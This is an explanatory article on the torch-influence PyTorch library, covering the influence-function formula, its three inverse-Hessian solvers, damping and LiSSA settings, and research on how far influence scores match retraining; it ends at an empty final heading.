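# torch-influence: a PyTorch library for computing influence functions

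## What does torch-influence compute, and what must a user supply?

torch-influence is a small open-source library for PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for building and training neural networks. It takes a trained model and estimates how the model's loss on chosen test examples would change if someone removed one training example and trained the model again. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, so lower is better.) Alston Lo and Juhan Bae of the University of Toronto released the library in 2022 as a companion to a research paper by Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

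torch-influence is a tool for training data attribution, which means estimating how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. For example, someone debugging an image classifier might want to know which training photographs led it to mistake a dog for a fish. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a test input and a training set and returns one real number per training example.

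The most direct way to get those numbers is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again without it, and measuring what changes. Doing this for every example in a training set of 50,000 takes 50,000 extra training runs. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this as computationally prohibitive even for small models, and *Under the Influence* (2026) describes it as infeasible for large language models. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation at the model's existing parameters. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how far a single observation can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique into modern machine learning, and torch-influence implements the method from that paper.

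### The influence formula

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where this curvature is strong, a small move away from the optimum raises the training loss a lot.

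Suppose there are N training examples with losses L₁ to L_N, and let J(θ) be the average loss. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise J, so the gradient of J is zero at θ*. Reducing the weight of example i by a small amount ε changes the objective to J(θ) − εL_i(θ). Setting ε = 1/N removes the example completely.

At the new optimum the gradient of this altered objective must again be zero. If the parameters have moved by a small amount Δ, the gradient of J has changed from zero to roughly HΔ, and it has to balance ε times the gradient of example i, written g_train. So HΔ ≈ ε g_train, which gives Δ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ g_train once ε = 1/N. The test loss changes by roughly its own gradient, g_test, multiplied by that move:

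**influence score = (1/N) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train**

The derivation assumes that J is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually break these assumptions, so the library's solvers add a small positive number, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting the matrix.

Koh and Liang explain that examples the model fits badly have large gradients, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the "resistance" of the other training points, so an example moves the parameters further when it pulls them in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains. They tested leaving out the inverse Hessian on a classifier separating handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then appeared helpful, though many were harmful.

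A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and even methods that avoid forming the matrix need substantial computation for each inverse-Hessian-vector product. Applying the formula in the order of the derivation requires one such product per training example. But because the Hessian is symmetric, H⁻¹ can act on the test gradient instead. The result, s_test = H⁻¹ g_test, does not depend on the training example, so each query needs only one inverse-Hessian-vector product, plus one gradient and one dot product per training example.

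Koh and Liang also checked the scores against actual retraining. They trained logistic regression (a simple classifier with a convex loss) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. On a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images, but this test was less demanding because they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh. Bae and colleagues later found much poorer agreement for neural networks.

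### An example with one parameter

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates what the sign of a score means and how large the error is. Let the loss on a target t be (θ − t)²/2, and let the training targets be 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average training loss is lowest at the mean of the targets, so θ* = 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a test target of 4, the test loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, so s_test is also −1. Each score is −1 times the training gradient, divided by 4.

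| Target removed | Training gradient | Influence score | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A positive score marks a helpful example. Removing the 6 moves the optimum from 3 to 2, further from the test target of 4, and raises the test loss from 0.5 to 2. The targets 1 and 2 have negative scores because they pull θ away from 4, so removing them would lower the test loss. torch-influence's documentation uses the same convention, in which each score estimates the test loss after removing the example minus the loss before. Koh and Liang instead define their basic quantity as the effect of giving an example more weight, and they leave out the factor 1/N. Multiplying their values by −1/N makes them comparable with torch-influence's scores.

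The score for the 6 is only half the true change because of two approximations. The formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.75, but it actually falls by 1 because the average is now taken over three targets instead of four. The formula also treats the test loss as linear, so it misses the extra 0.5 that comes from the curvature. These two errors go in the same direction for the 6. For the 1 they partly cancel, which makes that estimate much closer to the true change.

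Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With a thousand copies of each target, the score for deleting a single 6 is 0.00075, and the actual change is within 0.1% of that. Even with four examples, the scores rank the targets correctly.

### What the user writes, and what the library does with it

The user describes the losses in a subclass of `BaseObjective`, and a second class, `BaseInfluenceModule`, does the computing. This is the one-parameter example in code:

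```python
import torch
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
from torch_influence import AutogradInfluenceModule, BaseObjective

class Mean(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.theta = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.tensor([3.0]))

class ToyObjective(BaseObjective):
    def train_outputs(self, model, batch):
        return model.theta.expand(len(batch))

    def train_loss_on_outputs(self, outputs, batch):
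        return 0.5 * ((outputs - batch) ** 2).mean()

    def train_regularization(self, params):
        return 0.0 * params.sum()

    def test_loss(self, model, params, batch):
        return 0.5 * ((model.theta - batch) ** 2).mean()

train = DataLoader(torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 6.0]), batch_size=4)
test = DataLoader(torch.tensor([4.0]), batch_size=1)
toy = AutogradInfluenceModule(
    Mean(), ToyObjective(), train, test, torch.device("cpu"), damp=0.0)
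scores = toy.influences([0, 1, 2, 3], [0])   # -0.5, -0.25, 0, 0.75
```

The user implements four methods of `BaseObjective`. `train_outputs` runs the model on a batch, and `train_loss_on_outputs` computes the loss from the outputs. The library separates these two steps to support an optional approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which requires a loss that is convex in the outputs. `train_regularization` receives the trainable parameters as one long vector and returns any penalty on them. `test_loss` defines the quantity to explain, which need not resemble the training loss. For instance, if it returns the negative log-probability of a particular answer, the scores concern that answer.

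People often apply a weight penalty through the optimiser's settings instead of writing it into their loss function. The penalty still has to appear in `train_regularization`. Otherwise, the trained parameters don't minimise the objective given to the library.

`BaseInfluenceModule` takes the model, the objective, a loader for each dataset and a device. Its only abstract method, `inverse_hvp()`, multiplies a vector by the inverse Hessian. *Source code for torch_influence.modules* defines three subclasses that implement this method, one each for direct inversion (used above), conjugate gradient and LiSSA.

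The remaining steps follow the formula closely, as torch-influence's *Source code for torch_influence.base* shows. `stest()` computes the gradient of the test loss and passes it to `inverse_hvp()`. `influences()` calls `stest()`, takes the dot product of the resulting s_test vector with each requested training gradient, and divides by the size of the training dataset. Given several test indices, `influences()` averages their losses and returns one score per training example for the whole group, so scoring test examples separately takes separate calls. To score more training examples against the same test examples, a user can save the s_test vector and pass it back through the `stest` argument, which skips the solve.

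Both loss methods must return a mean over the batch. The library multiplies each batch's result by the batch size and later divides by the number of examples, so a summed training loss would count the batch size twice. With batches of 100, the Hessian would be about 100 times too large and the scores about 100 times too small, and the code would not raise an error.

The constructor also switches the model to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout (the random silencing of units during training) and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages, so that a gradient does not depend on chance or on which other examples are in the batch. The model stays in evaluation mode afterwards. The solvers also restore the parameters as new objects, so an optimiser created earlier would keep updating the old ones. Anyone who wants to resume training should call `model.train()` and build a new optimiser.

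torch-influence uses only the parameters that PyTorch marks as trainable. Freezing most of a network therefore makes the Hessian much smaller, but the scores then describe retraining only the unfrozen layers. The worked example included with torch-influence trains only the top layer of a pretrained Inception image network on dog and fish photographs from Koh and Liang's experiments, then searches for the most helpful and most harmful training images.

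Once s_test is available, the slow part of `influences()` is a loop that computes training gradients one example at a time. A pass over 50,000 examples requires 50,000 forward and backward passes at batch size one, which uses a GPU poorly. The method doesn't store these gradients, so the next query has to recompute them all. For many queries, it is better to compute all the s_test vectors first, then write a short loop that calls `train_loss_grad()` for each training example and multiplies the gradient by every s_test vector before computing the next one.

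### Regularisation

The library adds the penalty from `train_regularization` to the loss of every batch, including the single-example batches used to compute training gradients. Each g_train is therefore the gradient of the example's own loss plus the gradient of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is the same for every example, so it shifts all the scores for a query by the same amount, (1/N) times the dot product of s_test with that gradient. This shift can change the signs of the scores but not their ranking.

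Adding a penalty of 0.25θ² to the one-parameter example shows why the scores must include the penalty's gradient. The optimum moves to θ = 2 and the Hessian becomes 1.5. The library's scores for the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 are then −0.67, −0.33, 0 and 1. Without the penalty's gradient, they would be −0.33, 0, 0.33 and 1.33, and the target 3 would look helpful. Its correct score is 0, because retraining without it leaves the mean of the targets at 3 and the optimum at 2, so the test loss does not change.

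The library's treatment is correct for a user who would retrain with the same penalty added to the same kind of average loss, which is the normal case. Koh and Liang, and Bae and colleagues, likewise fold the penalty into each example's loss. This treatment also provides an easy check on a trained model. At an optimum the training gradients cancel, so the scores for one query over the whole training set must sum to zero, as they do in both versions of the example. A sum far from zero suggests that the model has not converged or that the objective misstates the penalty.

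### Project history

Lo wrote torch-influence as an undergraduate, during a research internship at the Vector Institute in Toronto under Bae and Roger Grosse. Lo's stated aims were to give researchers a minimal interface they could fit into existing work and to correct a few mathematical errors in earlier implementations. The project's README does not list these errors.

The repository dates from 1 July 2022 and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users install the library from source by cloning the repository and running `pip install -e .` inside it. The installation instructions mistakenly use the folder name `torch_influence`, but cloning creates `torch-influence`. Bae, Nathan Ng and Lo also published a version for JAX, Google's numerical computing framework, in a repository that Ecosyste.ms dates to November 2022.

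Development of torch-influence appears to have stopped. The last push was on 17 June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The index's snapshot of 17 August 2025 lists 89 stars, 12 forks, three open issues and one tagged version.

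## How do the three solvers work, and what does each cost?

Each solver multiplies the test gradient by the inverse of the damped Hessian, which gives s_test. `AutogradInfluenceModule` builds the whole matrix and inverts it. `CGInfluenceModule` and `LiSSAInfluenceModule` avoid building the matrix by using only Hessian-vector products (H multiplied by a vector v). Automatic differentiation can compute each product with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

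### Damping

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only scales or flips. Its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which measures the curvature of the training loss in that direction. Applying the inverse Hessian divides by these eigenvalues, which works well when they are all comfortably above zero, but in neural networks some usually aren't. If a network has more parameters than its data can determine, the training loss is flat in some directions, so their eigenvalues are zero and the division fails. If training stops early, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions, which makes their eigenvalues negative.

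Damping adds a number λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 1.01, while an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 0.01, so the inverse multiplies that direction by 100. If an eigenvalue is negative, too little damping can increase the magnitude of its multiplier. For example, λ = 0.001 changes an eigenvalue of −0.005 to −0.004, and its multiplier from −200 to −250. To make every eigenvalue positive, λ has to exceed the size of the most negative one, and Klochkov and Liu (2024) point out in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are not necessarily small.

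Damping also changes what the scores estimate. Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula approximates retraining with an extra penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², on moving away from the trained parameters. If λ is much larger than all the eigenvalues, the inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, and the scores rank examples by the dot product of the two gradients.

Klochkov and Liu tested how much is lost by leaving out the inverse Hessian. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, then measured the similarity of every pair using gradients from the language model OPT 1.3B. Unrelated sentences generally scored as more similar with plain gradients than with the inverse Hessian. With the inverse Hessian, a sentence and its paraphrase were consistently more similar than unrelated sentences were. They attribute this to the inverse suppressing high-curvature directions, which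 plausibly carry features common to most text, such as sentence structure. This is a small experiment on one model, but it is a reason not to raise λ further than stability requires.

torch-influence has no default for `damp`, so the user has to choose a value. The example in torch-influence's README, *torch influence*, uses 0.001.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

The conjugate gradient and LiSSA classes accept `gnh=True`, which replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. `AutogradInfluenceModule` has no such option.

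Write y for the model's outputs on an example, J for the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y for the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Hessian of that example's loss is then

**JᵀH_yJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂yₖ) ∇²yₖ**

The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps the first term and drops the second, which comes from the curvature of the network. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the first term has no negative eigenvalues. It can have zero eigenvalues, so it still needs damping.

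Suppose a model has one parameter and outputs θ², with loss (θ² − 1)²/2. At θ = 0.5, the first term, which is the Gauss-Newton value, is 1 and the second is −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5. At the optimum θ = 1, the error is zero, so the Gauss-Newton value and the true curvature are both 4. They are also equal for any model whose outputs are linear in its parameters.

torch-influence computes the product with a vector v in three steps, without forming any of these matrices:

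1. A Jacobian-vector product gives Jv, the rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along v.
2. A Hessian-vector product on the loss alone turns this into H_yJv.
3. A vector-Jacobian product multiplies by Jᵀ and returns the result to parameter space.

The code then adds the full curvature of the penalty from `train_regularization`. The README's example penalty, 0.01‖θ‖², adds 0.02 to every eigenvalue, twenty times as much as the example's `damp` of 0.001.

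### Direct inversion

The constructor of `AutogradInfluenceModule` computes the Hessians of the individual batches and averages them over the training set. It then adds the damping, inverts the result and stores the inverse. Each later query needs only one matrix-vector multiplication, so this solver is well suited to many queries on a very small model.

According to the documentation, computing the Hessian takes O(nd²) time and inverting it takes O(d³), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of parameters. With ten times as many parameters, the inversion therefore takes a thousand times as much work. Memory usually runs out before computing time becomes the limit. In 32-bit numbers, the Hessian takes 400 MB for 10,000 parameters and 4 TB for 1,000,000, and the code holds several matrices of that size at once while it adds up the batches.

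Setting `check_eigvals=True` makes the constructor log the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the damped matrix and raise an error if any is negative. The check is off by default, and without it an indefinite Hessian produces scores with no warning.

A two-parameter example makes the solvers easy to compare. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0, so the second direction is flat. With `damp=0.01`, the damped matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01. For a test gradient v = (1, 1), direct inversion returns the exact answer, (1, 100).

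### Conjugate gradient

Solving (H + λI)u = v is equivalent to minimizing the convex quadratic ½uᵀ(H + λI)u − vᵀu. Conjugate gradient starts from u = 0 and reduces this quadratic step by step. It chooses each direction so that the new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones, then moves the distance that lowers the quadratic most.

In the example, the first step goes along v to (1.98, 1.98), which overshoots in the steep direction and covers little of the distance in the shallow one. The second step goes along (−0.019, 1.941) with a step length of 50.5 and reaches (1, 100). In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. Large models have too many distinct eigenvalues to run that many steps, so in practice people stop once the remaining error is small.

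`CGInfluenceModule` calls the `cg` function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. To compute each product for `cg`, torch-influence goes through the whole training set, averages the batch products and adds the damping. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, each iteration takes 500 batch products. The method uses little memory because it keeps only a few vectors of length d. Unlike direct inversion, it stores nothing that another query could reuse, so the solver has to run again for each new test gradient.

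The method assumes a positive definite matrix, meaning one whose eigenvalues are all positive. It also assumes that the matrix stays the same between iterations, so the training dataset should not apply random augmentation. torch-influence passes extra keyword arguments to SciPy, and `maxiter` is worth setting because SciPy's default iteration limit is ten times the number of parameters. torch-influence discards the code SciPy returns to show whether the solver converged, so a run that stops at the limit looks the same as a successful one.

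### LiSSA

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) avoids full passes over the data. It builds up the inverse from a series, and each step uses one random mini-batch. In outline, `LiSSAInfluenceModule` does this:

```python
total = 0
for r in range(repeat):
    h = v.clone()
    for batch in random_batches(depth):
        h = v + h - (hvp(batch, h) + damp * h) / scale
    total = total + h / scale
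s_test = total / repeat
```

If h stops changing, v equals (H + λI)h/scale, so h is `scale` times the wanted answer. Dividing h by `scale` at the end corrects for this.

`depth` is the number of steps in a run, and `repeat` is the number of independent runs to average. `scale` shrinks each step to keep the recursion stable, and `damp` is λ. The batch size comes from `train_loader`, and the library samples examples with replacement. A query takes `repeat` × `depth` batch products, regardless of the dataset's size. With the 50,000 examples above, one run at a depth of 1,000 takes as much computation as two conjugate gradient iterations. Because the batches are random, repeated queries give slightly different scores unless the user fixes PyTorch's random seed.

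Without sampling noise, a direction with damped curvature a ends at

**(1/a) × [1 − (1 − a/scale)^(depth + 1)]**

The bracket approaches 1 quickly when a is large and slowly when it is small. These are the results for the two-parameter example:

| Solver and settings | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | 1 | 100 |
| Conjugate gradient, 2 steps | 1 | 100 |
| LiSSA, scale 2, depth 100 | 1 | 39.7 |
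| LiSSA, scale 2, depth 1,000 | 1 | 99.3 |
| LiSSA, scale 0.4, depth 100 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 92.2 |

At a depth of 100, the steep direction has converged, but the flat one has covered only 40% of the distance. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping, since both shrink the result in low-curvature directions. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb for the equivalent damping, which is `scale`/`depth` in torch-influence's terms. For scale 2 and depth 100 this is 0.02, and damping the exact solution by that much would give 33 for the second entry, fairly close to 39.7. At a depth of 1,000 the rule predicts 83, well short of the actual 99.3. The rule is useful as a warning about short runs, but it overestimates the shrinkage in long ones. More repeats don't reduce the shrinkage, because every run stops at the same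 depth.

With a scale of 0.4, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by 1 − 1/0.4 = −1.5, so the estimate flips sign and grows. Without noise, the recursion is stable only if `scale` is more than half the largest damped eigenvalue. The documentation says `scale` should be at least the largest eigenvalue, which also prevents the sign from flipping. In 32-bit arithmetic, this run would overflow after about 220 steps. A shorter run would return a finite but meaningless vector, and torch-influence does not check for either problem. The user can pass a `debug_callback` function, which receives h at each step, and check whether the size of h levels off. The documentation of curvlinops, another PyTorch library for working with curvature matrices, warns that such series can diverge or converge slowly and recommends conjugate gradient for better accuracy.

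torch-influence's documentation contains a small mistake here. It writes the series as a sum starting at t = 1, but the code begins with h = v and so includes the t = 0 term. The code is right. Without that term, the first entry in the example would settle at 0.5 instead of 1 when the scale is 2.

### Choosing LiSSA's settings

Klochkov and Liu derive LiSSA's settings from the curvature, so users don't need to search for them. LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent on the same quadratic function that conjugate gradient minimises, with a learning rate of 1/`scale`. They therefore recommend setting `scale` to the largest eigenvalue plus the damping, and making the number of steps proportional to `scale`/`damp`.

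Their main new result concerns the batch size. A scale that is safe for the average Hessian may be unsafe for a single batch, whose curvature can be much higher. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one training example in a hundred and zero for the rest, so its average curvature is 1. With batches of one and a scale of 2, most steps leave the error unchanged, but one in a hundred multiplies it by −49. The average squared error then grows 25-fold at every step, even though the average multiplier is 0.5. It shrinks only with batches of at least 34.

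Under Klochkov and Liu's rule, the batch size should be at least about twice the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by its largest eigenvalue. The rule assumes that curvature varies only moderately between batches, which is not true in the contrived case above. They derive this condition for classification under some assumptions about the gradients, and support it with numerical checks on image and language models. The rule applies only to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so torch-influence users who follow it should set `gnh=True`.

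Both quantities can be estimated from Hessian-vector products alone. These are the values that Klochkov and Liu recommend for a damping of 5:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 270 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 470 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 780 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 7B (text) | 1,600 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
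| Mistral 7B (text) | 5,600 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like an error, since the reported trace and eigenvalue give about 90. For the language models, one ordinary passage of text contains enough tokens.

These step counts come from the formula 2 × `scale`/`damp`, so they depend heavily on the damping. That many steps brings the estimate along a completely flat direction about 86% of the way to its final value. With the README's `damp` of 0.001 instead of 5, the formula gives about 540,000 steps for ResNet-18. Anyone who combines weak damping with a few thousand steps is in effect using much stronger damping than they set.

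To test the batch-size rule, Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps with batches of 10, 100 and 200, and tracked how quickly the scores on 500 test images settled. They averaged ten runs with batches of 10 to match the data used by one run with batches of 100. The scores still settled more slowly than with either larger batch, so raising `repeat` is a poor substitute for a larger batch.

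A solver can converge and still give an inaccurate score. Klochkov and Liu checked LiSSA's scores for 25 ImageNet training images against the effects of fine-tuning. For each image, they fine-tuned the network on an objective that changes the image's weight while keeping the model close to its existing predictions and parameters. The score and the measured effect matched closely for some images, were both near zero for others, and were both large but disagreed for a third group. They suggest that fine-tuning had moved the models in the third group too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, which a better solver cannot fix.

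Their own implementation can run LiSSA on language models with 7 billion parameters, using a machine with four A100 GPUs. It approximates the Jacobian-vector product by nudging the parameters slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs, so each Gauss-Newton product takes three forward passes and one backward pass. torch-influence instead computes the same derivatives exactly, using PyTorch's automatic differentiation.

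### Differences from earlier implementations

Two years before torch-influence appeared, Kamoi (2020) wrote in *PyTorch Implementation of Influence Function* that no general PyTorch implementation came with reliable tests. It is unclear which errors Lo set out to correct, but torch-influence's damping differs in an important way from that of one older library.

Darkon is a 2017 library for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence* (2017) contains this LiSSA update:

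**h ← v + (1 − damping) h − Hh/scale**

torch-influence divides the damping term by `scale`, and Darkon does not. Darkon's recursion therefore settles on the inverse of H + (damping × scale)I. Its defaults are a damping of 0.01 and a scale of 10,000, so the effective damping is 100. By the eigenvalues in the table above, that is enough to swamp all but the steepest directions of a typical network.

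This also changes what `scale` does. In torch-influence, it affects the speed and stability of the recursion but not the answer that a long run approaches, whereas in Darkon it affects the answer too. For the two-parameter example with a damping of 0.01, Darkon's update would approach 50 for the second entry at a scale of 2, and 10 at a scale of 10. torch-influence would approach 100 at either scale. A user moving settings from Darkon to torch-influence should multiply the old damping by the old scale.

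Two earlier PyTorch tools have similar settings. *simple_influence*, part of the language-processing library AllenNLP, defaults to a damping of 0.003, a scale of 10,000 and batches of 8. *Influence Functions for PyTorch* (pytorch-influence-functions) defaults to a damping of 0.01, a scale of 25 and a depth of 5,000. Their documentation does not give the update formula, so it is unclear whether they divide the damping by the scale.

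Defaults like these are risky because the right values depend on the model. A scale of 25 would make LiSSA diverge on a network whose largest eigenvalue is 270, like Klochkov and Liu's ResNet-18. pytorch-influence-functions also repeats Koh and Liang's advice that the depth times the number of runs should equal the size of the training set. In Klochkov and Liu's analysis, the number of steps depends on the curvature and the damping, not on the size of the training set. torch-influence sets no defaults for `damp`, `scale`, `depth` or `repeat`, which makes it slower to start using but avoids silently applying values chosen for another model.

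## How far can the scores be trusted, and what has the library been used for?

For a neural network, the influence formula can give different results from retraining even when the solver is exact. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared scores with retraining on networks of increasing size and concluded that the scores are often wrong for deep networks.

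The first tests used networks small enough for exact Hessian inversion, trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing exact inversion with a stochastic estimate made only a small difference, so the solver was not the main cause of the low correlations.

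Larger networks gave mixed results. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.46 and VGG13 reached 0.67. VGG13 did better without weight decay, at 0.79, so the Iris result does not hold everywhere. These figures cover only the 40 training images with the highest scores. Agreement was much worse when Basu and colleagues tested lower-scoring images on the small MNIST network.

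On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining results were unreliable. Training for two more epochs with nothing removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

Basu and colleagues partly blamed the fragility of influence functions on the sharper curvature of deep networks. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the scores.

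### Five differences from retraining

Bae and colleagues, whose paper torch-influence accompanies, replied that the scores answer a different question from the one people usually assume. They went from full retraining to an influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measured how far the network's outputs on the training set moved at each step. These are the average distances for ResNet-20 on MNIST and for a two-layer transformer language model:

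| Source of mismatch | What changes at this step | ResNet-20 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones | 4.4 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | A penalty keeps the parameters close to their trained values | 4.1 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | A new objective treats the trained model as already optimal | 4.9 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | Simple local approximations replace the network and its loss | 0.001 | 5.0 |
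| Solver | LiSSA replaces direct optimisation | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The first three rows measure differences between the questions being answered, and only the last two measure errors in computing an answer. For the transformer, the first three add up to 150 and the last two add up to 8. For logistic regression, all five are zero to three decimal places.

The warm-start gap arises because a neural network has many good solutions, and where training starts affects which one it reaches. The influence formula describes a small move away from the existing solution, so it cannot predict a jump to a different one. Basu and colleagues had earlier found that restarting from the trained parameters gave similar results to training from scratch, but Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap was one of the largest sources of mismatch. Damping causes the proximity gap.

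The non-convergence gap exists because people usually stop training a network before it reaches an optimum. Retraining then also improves the fit to the remaining examples, which can change the loss far more than the deletion does. Suppose, in the one-parameter example with a thousand copies of each target, that training stopped at θ = 2 instead of the optimum, 3. For the test target of 4, the score for deleting a single 6 is 0.002. Retraining to convergence without that 6 moves θ to almost exactly 3 and lowers the test loss by 1.5. Retraining with the 6 included would lower the loss by an amount within 0.001 of that.

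torch-influence's documentation therefore defines a score in a way that is misleading for a model that has not converged, since the loss difference it describes is −1.5 in this example. The sum of a query's scores, which is zero at an optimum, estimates how much further training would lower the test loss. In this example, the sum is 2 and the actual drop is 1.5.

A fairer comparison continues training twice from the same parameters, once with the example and once without it, and takes the difference. When Bae and colleagues did this with networks trained on four datasets, the correlation with the scores was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they continued training only without the example. The run on the full dataset can be reused for every deletion, so a user checking scores this way needs only one run in addition to the run for each deleted example.

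### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues call the question that the scores do answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters reached by removing an example's loss while staying close to the trained model's predictions and weights. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, wherever training stopped, yᵢ(θ) the model's outputs on example i, and L(θ) the loss on the example to remove. The PBRF minimises

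**(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) − (1/N) L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²**

- The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new outputs minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old outputs. For squared error, written as half the squared difference from the target, this is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities.
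- The second term cancels the removed example's contribution to the training loss, which pushes the model towards fitting that example less well.
- The third term is the same penalty that damping adds.

If the loss is convex in the outputs, the first term is never negative and is zero at θˢ. Without the second term, the trained model therefore minimizes this objective, even if training stopped early. In the example where training stopped at θ = 2, the PBRF with no damping moves θ to 1.999 and raises the test loss by 0.002, which matches the score.

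This match follows from the PBRF objective. Approximating its first term by a quadratic and its second by a linear function gives the solution θˢ + (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹g_train, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. A torch-influence score with `gnh=True` is based on the same change from θˢ, so it differs from the PBRF only because of linearisation and solver errors.

### How well the scores match the PBRF

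For each model and dataset, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They computed the scores using LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, averaging five runs at a depth of 5,000 or 10,000, so each solve took 25,000 or 50,000 mini-batch products. The damping was 0.001 for most models and 0.01 for the transformer. They tried scales from 10 to 500 to find one at which LiSSA converged.

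These are the Pearson correlations between the predicted changes in test loss and the changes measured in three ways, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Model | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
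| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The scores track the PBRF closely but are nearly useless for predicting an individual retraining run. The correlation of −0.55 is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment. Neither value would make the scores useful for that prediction, and 20 deletions are too few for a precise estimate. With that many, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about 5% of the time.

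The scores match the PBRF less closely in rank order, which matters more to someone looking for the most influential examples. The rank correlations were 0.77 for VGG13, 0.76 for ResNet-20 and only 0.52 for LeNet, despite LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the other examples are poorly ordered.

Bae and colleagues also compared the Gauss-Newton Hessian with the ordinary Hessian, using multilayer perceptrons on four datasets. The rank correlations with the PBRF were 0.91 to 0.94 with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and 0.71 to 0.88 with the ordinary Hessian. This is another reason for torch-influence users to set `gnh=True` for neural networks.

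One experiment tested whether the PBRF is useful in practice by giving random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set. It then ranked every image by self-influence, which is the estimated change in an image's loss when that image is removed from the training set. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because the model can fit it only by memorising it. The top 20% of images ranked by the PBRF contained over 80% of the wrong labels, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20% of them. The influence scores were similarly effective.

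The experiment compared these rankings only with random selection. Ranking images by their training loss is a natural alternative that requires one forward pass per image. Computing self-influence in torch-influence takes a lot of computation because each image requires its own inverse-Hessian-vector product, so scoring a tenth of MNIST requires 6,000 solves.

### Limits of this evidence

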